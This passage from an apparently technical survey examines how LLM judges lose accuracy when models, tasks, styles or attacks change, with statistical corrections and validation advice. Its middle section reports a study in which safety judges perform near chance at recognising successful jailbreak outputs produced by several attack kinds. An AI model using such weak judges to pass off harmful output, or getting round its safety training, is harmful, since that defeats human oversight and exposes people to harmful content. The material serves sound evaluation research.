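| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's labels for both models | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.057 (−0.106 to −0.010) |
| PPI++, own labels, same total number | −0.009 (−0.084 to 0.059) | −0.008 (−0.083 to 0.060) |

The bias formula accounts for most of Mistral Large's error. It predicts that the shared correction underestimates Gemma's accuracy by 5.4 points, and the actual error was about 7 points.

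An interval for ΔJ can include zero even when the error rates differ, because the calibration set may be too small to show the difference. J also adds sensitivity and specificity together, which can hide a change in either one. In maths, Mistral Large's sensitivity was 6 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen (interval 2 to 10 points). The "correct code" comment is a stronger example, because it barely changed GPT-4o's J but caused an error of 20 points. Comparing sensitivity and specificity separately would reveal more than ΔJ, although it wouldn't have given a clear warning for Gemma 4 in maths.

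Fiedler describes J and ΔJ as warning signals, not as a test that a comparison can pass. If they look bad, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most convenient result.

A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large passed 72% of Gemma's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The two large errors cancelled out, so the raw gap of 2.5 percentage points almost matched the true gap of 2.6.

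Reusing error rates also causes problems outside multiple-choice questions. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared the success rates of AI agents. The raw judge scores misstated the gap between two agents by 4.3 points on average. Correcting them with error rates from another agent raised the average error to 6.7 points and worsened the result in 58% of the 180 comparisons. The size of the average increase is uncertain, since one of the two published intervals just includes no change.

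### Why PPI++ also missed

In biology, PPI++ correctly identified the better model but estimated its lead at 13 to 15 points when the true lead was 5. Three of its four confidence intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler attributes this to the judges' poor quality.

When J is small, λ is also small, and PPI++ relies almost entirely on the labelled questions. For Gemma's answers with Mistral Large as the judge, λ is about 0.05. The estimates from both judges imply that Gemma was right on about 81% of the calibration questions and Qwen on about 68%. On the test questions, the figures were 77% and 72%. The random split apparently favoured Gemma in the calibration set, giving it a lead of about 13 points. A good judge's scores would have shown that the test questions were relatively harder for Gemma and easier for Qwen, but these judges were too weak to correct much of the difference.

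The intervals are also somewhat too narrow for this comparison. They describe the models' accuracy on biology questions in general, while Fiedler checks them against accuracy on one set of test questions, which has its own random variation.

Better statistics can't make up for a judge this weak. Even with 239 biology questions labelled for both models, the margin of error on the lead was about 5 points, as large as the lead itself. Reducing it to 2 points would take around 1,650 labelled questions, more than twice the 717 biology questions in the benchmark.

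## Judges on models and material they were not validated on

In Fiedler's biology comparison, reusing one model's labels for another made the estimate worse because the judge treated the two models differently. A new model is one kind of distribution shift, a difference between the material a team checked the judge on and the material the judge now grades. How much of an old hand-labelled set is still useful depends on what has changed.

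### What an old labelled set still covers

| What has changed | What the old set still shows | New human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Share of good answers | Sensitivity and specificity, if the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is good | Few or none |
| Model being graded | Little, until a check shows similar error rates | A sample of the new model's answers |
| Writing style | Little, for the same reason | A sample in the new style |
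| Task or language | Almost nothing | A new set |
| Judge or grading prompt | Nothing, until the new judge regrades the old answers | None, if the material is the same |

A change in the share of good answers is the mildest case. Suppose a judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 10% of harmless ones. If half of the answers are harmful, 90% of its flags are correct, but if only 5% are harmful, 32% are correct. The judge's sensitivity and specificity carry over, but its precision (the share of flags that are correct), exact agreement and kappa do not.

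However, whatever changes the share of wrong answers often affects the judge too. When a team moves to harder questions, more answers are wrong, and the mistakes are usually harder to spot.

Fiedler points out that a team can check a new judge on answers people have already labelled, so no one has to label anything again. The check is worth doing because an upgrade may not help. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of the model MiniMax, from M2 to M2.7, on several sets of human verdicts. On the pairwise sets, accuracy changed by at most 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the nine tests between neighbouring releases was significant.

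Two releases of a judge model can be equally accurate and still not be interchangeable. If a new release corrects 40 of the old one's errors but gets wrong 40 verdicts that the old one got right, its accuracy is the same, but 80 verdicts have changed. Those changes could favour one of the models on a leaderboard.

### Safety judges and jailbreak outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines shifts in model, attack and subject matter together. It tests whether LLM judges can recognise a successful jailbreak, a harmful answer obtained by getting round a model's safety training. The researchers put 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four open models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. They made each request directly and with four kinds of attack.

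The StrongREJECT judge screened the outputs, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and had Labelbox, a data-labelling company, label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (one passage of the paper gives 6,442). The scale ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers reviewed 90 of the Labelbox labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

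People rated 1,437 of the outputs harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the two percentages and gives 78%. That can't be right, because the paper also reports fewer outputs at each higher score from 1 to 5, which would limit the harmful share to 60%. StrongREJECT was therefore wrong about nearly four in five of the labelled outputs.

The researchers then tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. To compare models and attacks, they used 2,746 outputs. Half the outputs from each combination of model and attack were harmful, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%.

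| Shift | Example |
|---|---|
| Attack | JailJudge's AUROC on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack |
| Model | With direct requests, HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's outputs and 58% of Gemma-3-27B's |
| Subject matter | Average accuracy was 70% on the 41 easiest requests, compared with 53% or 57% on all 100 (the paper gives both) |

AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful output higher than a random harmless one, and random guessing gives 0.5. With values this low, moving the cut-off between "harmful" and "harmless" would not fix the judge. Averaging the judges' scores didn't help much either.

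### How far the coin-flip result reaches

The near-chance accuracy applies only to outputs that StrongREJECT had flagged. Because StrongREJECT flags every output in the balanced set, it would score exactly 50% there, regardless of its accuracy on other outputs. Any judge that tends to flag the same outputs will also score close to 50%.

Suppose an attack produces 1,000 outputs and StrongREJECT flags 100 of them. Another judge is right on 54 of those 100 and on 99% of the other 900, which are mostly refusals. Its overall accuracy is 94.5%, so these results are compatible with the high agreement with people in earlier validations. But the flagged outputs matter most for a jailbreak benchmark, because they determine whether an attack counts as a success.

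The selection also makes it hard to tell how much of the low accuracy comes from distribution shift. Direct requests involve no attack, yet they produced some of the hardest outputs to judge for Llama-3.1-8B. The study has no comparison set of ordinary outputs selected in the same way.

Differences within the set are better evidence of a shift, since every output went through the same filter. But the 13-point gap between Llama and Gemma is uncertain. Its margin of error would be 12 points if both combinations had the average of about 137 outputs. The researchers also singled out this pair from many.

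Some disagreement may also come from the definition of harm. The annotators counted an output as harmful if it complied with the request, even if its instructions would not work. A judge that looks for usable harmful content would not count some of those outputs as harmful.

### Corrected success rates and easier requests

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes several remedies, including multiplying an attack's reported success rate by the judge's precision. If the judge reports success on 80% of requests and 25% of those reports are correct, the corrected rate is 20%. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate had the lowest corrected rate. That attack makes many attempts at each request, which gives the judge many chances to mistake a failure for a success.

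This correction is rough. It leaves out harmful outputs that the filter missed, because nobody labelled the unflagged ones. It also applies a per-output precision to a per-request success rate. The chance that at least one flagged output is harmful rises with the number the judge flags for the same request. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, that chance is 22% for one flag, 71% for five and 92% for ten.

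The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request instead of stopping at the first. This will help less than you would expect from these figures, because a judge that misinterprets a request may misjudge every output for it.

Another remedy is ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 requests that the judges handled best. Part of the rise in accuracy to 70% is due to chance, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. Even if all 100 requests were equally hard, picking the best 41 would raise average accuracy by roughly 3 to 9 points, depending on the number of outputs and how much the judges' errors overlap.

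An accuracy of 70% on a balanced set is still low. It corresponds to a Youden's J of 0.40, so the measured gap between two attacks would be two-fifths of the true gap. A benchmark of easily judged requests also can't show how models handle harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda.

The third product is JudgeStressTest, a set of 971 outputs for testing new judges. At most one of the four judges got each output right. The judges' errors overlap heavily. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51% to 59%, but each was right only 17% to 30% of the time when all the others were wrong. For some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict, so a panel of them would not have helped.

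### The same answers in another style

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolate the effect of style. They had a language model rewrite 100 answers, half of them harmful, each in three ordinary styles. People then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. Their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting hardly ever changed the correct verdict.

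A list format slightly improved the accuracy of all four judges. Another style had the largest effect:

| Judge | Harmful answers missed | Harmless answers flagged | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 0.66 → 0.50 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 0.40 → 0.26 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 0.86 → 0.82 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 0.84 → 0.80 |

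Three of the judges became more lenient and one became stricter. HarmBench's classifier missed 18 of 50 answers, up from 6, an increase well beyond chance. WildGuard's increase from 1 to 6 could be chance.

Correcting scores with the original error rates would make them less accurate here. Suppose 20% of a model's answers are harmful and all are in this style. HarmBench's classifier flags 24% of the model's answers, which is close to the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the original error rates lowers the estimate to 3%.

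Judges also differ in how they react to framing added around an answer. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested eight safety judges and found that most barely react to it, while a few react strongly. Their paper shares the title *Style Over Substance* with Wu and Aji's.

### One hundred outputs for every new method

Researchers who propose a new attack or defence usually score it with an existing judge. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues argue in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2026, first posted in 2025) that these researchers should also check by hand that the judge still works, for example on 100 outputs.

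Results from HarmBench's classifier and StrongREJECT on 5.27 million outputs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular models, even though those models all derive from Mistral 7B. At least one judge must have been wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which because it had no human labels.

Hand-labelling 100 outputs from each of two methods is enough to detect a bias of 24 points, but probably not one of 5 points. If the judge is right on about 90% of the outputs from each method, the margin of error on the difference in its accuracy between them is about 8 points.

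Researchers can get a rough estimate of both false alarms and missed harms by labelling 50 flagged and 50 unflagged outputs and weighting each group by its share of all outputs.

Beyer and colleagues also present the opposing view that imperfect judges are the only practical option at scale, and that machine learning has advanced before with flawed measures. This is a reasonable defence of using judges to find large improvements, but not of using them to compare two methods that differ by a few points.

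### Judges outside their training tasks

Changing the task can cause larger errors than changing the model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* tested four open models fine-tuned as judges. JudgeLM and PandaLM were trained to compare pairs of answers, Prometheus to score single answers, and Auto-J to do both.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test (pairs) | PandaLM's test (pairs) | Prometheus's test (correlation of scores) | MT-Bench |
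|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM-7B | 82.4% | 68.2% | 0.40 | 48.7% |
| PandaLM-7B | 66.4% | 69.0% | 0.42 | 55.2% |
| Auto-J-13B | 77.8% | 72.2% | 0.61 | 51.7% |
| Prometheus-13B | 24.6% | 29.0% | 0.86 | 53.2% |
| GPT-4 | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.74 | 66.9% |

Changing the grading format hurt performance the most. Auto-J did better than PandaLM on PandaLM's own test, which also uses pairs of answers, but Prometheus was almost useless at choosing between two answers. When it scored each answer separately and the higher score won, its accuracy on JudgeLM's test rose to 54.2%. All four judges were also well behind GPT-4 on the two-turn conversations in MT-Bench.

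GPT-4 generated the gold labels for JudgeLM's and Prometheus's tests, so those columns partly measure how well a judge imitates GPT-4. People labelled PandaLM's test. These judges are small models from 2023, and their scores are mainly of historical interest.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, found a milder form of the problem in newer models. They trained three judges, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. On olympiad-style mathematics, judges trained on answers from older, weaker models always did worse on answers from newer, stronger ones.

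Judges trained on the stronger models' answers also usually did worse on the weaker models' answers, so that drop probably isn't only due to stronger models making subtler mistakes. Retraining on the newer answers raised accuracy on them by up to 7.6 points. Nearly all the judges also did worse on questions outside their training data, even when the answers came from the same models.

### Rankings that change with the benchmark

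Judges not fine-tuned for grading can also do well on one kind of material and badly on another. Norman and colleagues ranked 21 judges by kappa on three benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench, 20th on JudgeBench and 17th on RewardBench. (The abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the results table shows 15.) DeepSeek V3.2 fell from third on MT-Bench to 13th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth.

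Small differences in kappa explain some of this movement. The kappas on MT-Bench range only from 0.38 to 0.51, so a few hundredths can move a judge several places. Llama's fall is too large to explain this way. Its kappa was slightly higher than Claude Haiku 4.5's on MT-Bench (0.47 to 0.44) but far lower on JudgeBench (0.28 to 0.65).

JudgeBench and RewardBench rank judges similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.89 calculated from the published kappas. MT-Bench's ranking correlates with each of theirs at only about 0.5, probably because MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench tests whether a judge can identify the correct one. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one that measures agreement with human preferences and one that measures correctness.

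The three benchmarks cover only English. Beyer and colleagues note that developers also train and test safety judges mostly on English, so a good result in English is weak evidence about a judge's accuracy in other languages, such as Hindi.

### Whether stronger judges generalise better

Many of these failures come from small or old judges, and newer ones may cope better with unfamiliar material. The results from 2026 partly support this. Norman and colleagues report that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 stayed in the top three on all three benchmarks, but in their table Opus is fourth on RewardBench, only 0.007 behind second place.

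These two judges also contradicted themselves less often on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench when the order of the answers changed, whereas the median judge's rate rose from 9% on MT-Bench to 17% on JudgeBench. Yang and colleagues likewise found that more accurate judges were less sensitive to order, with a correlation of −0.96 across eight judges on LLMBar. MiniMax M2.7 still changed 14.7% of its verdicts.

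The benefit of using a more capable judge varies by dataset. In the same study, Qwen3-32B beat Qwen3-1.7B by 21.5 points on LLMBar and 6.3 points on votes from Chatbot Arena. It was 1 point worse on PandaLM's test and 6.5 points worse on a set of graded technical answers, though both of those differences could be due to chance. No judge came first on all four datasets.

A better judge can also treat models more unequally. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 4 31B had a higher J than Mistral Large for both of the models it graded, but its J also differed more between the two models (by 0.35, compared with 0.29 for Mistral Large). A team that chose Gemma 4 for its higher J would still need labels for each model.

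The studies of jailbreaks and restyled answers didn't test any frontier judges, so it is unknown whether the best current models make the same mistakes. These models' record elsewhere is a good reason to expect a smaller loss of accuracy on new material, but it takes a small check to estimate the loss for a particular model or style.

### Labels that support a wider claim

Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe a way to reuse labels without assuming that they still apply:

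1. Use gold labels for one model's answers to learn how the judge's scores relate to true quality.
2. For each new model, time period or group of users, collect a small fresh sample of gold labels.
3. Test whether the predicted scores are too high or too low on average.
4. If they are, recalibrate with new labels or make no claim about the model's absolute score.

The test covered 4,961 prompts and five set-ups of language models. The original calibration worked for three of the new set-ups and failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose average score it overestimated by 0.31. The gold labels came from GPT-5, so the test shows that one judge's scores can predict another's, but it can't reveal errors that both judges share.

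A calibration can also pass the test because the sample is too small to reveal its error. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.25, 25 labels give a margin of about 0.10 on the average error. An average error of 0.31 would be obvious, but one of 0.05 would usually go undetected. Reducing the margin to 0.05 takes about 96 labels. It is safer to decide in advance how large an average error is acceptable, and to reuse the calibration only if the whole interval around the measured average is within that limit.

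Covering every combination of model, task and style soon becomes expensive. Five models, four tasks and two styles make 40 combinations, so 100 labels for each would require 4,000 labels. A team could instead spread 500 labels evenly, with 100 per model, 125 per task and 250 per style, which is enough to estimate the judge's accuracy separately for each one. But each combination would have only 12 or 13 labels, so the team could still miss a judge that fails only when one model writes in one style.

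A claim about models outside the set needs a different test. The team should leave out one model, set the prompt, the cut-off and any correction using the others, and then check the judge on the omitted model's answers. It should repeat this for each model, and can do the same with tasks and styles.

The number of models then limits the claim more than the number of labels does. A judge that passes this check on all five models could still fail it on up to 45% of similar models, by the same calculation as for a judge with no errors on 40 items. With 20 models, the limit is 14%. Both figures assume that the tested models are a random sample of those the judge will grade, which is false if it will also grade next year's models.

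Teams should state the scope of their results. For example, a team might report that a specific version of a judge, using a specific prompt, agreed with trained reviewers on 91% (interval 88% to 93%) of 400 English customer-support answers, 100 from each of four named models. The team should also give sensitivity and specificity for each model. Bloom's 40 transcripts would support a much narrower statement.

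The scope of a judge's validation includes a date, because providers can change a hosted model without announcing it, as Norman and colleagues warn. A team can detect such changes with little effort by having the judge regrade the same labelled answers every month. If more verdicts change than random variation between runs would explain, the judge has probably changed, and the team should recalculate its error rates before using it again.
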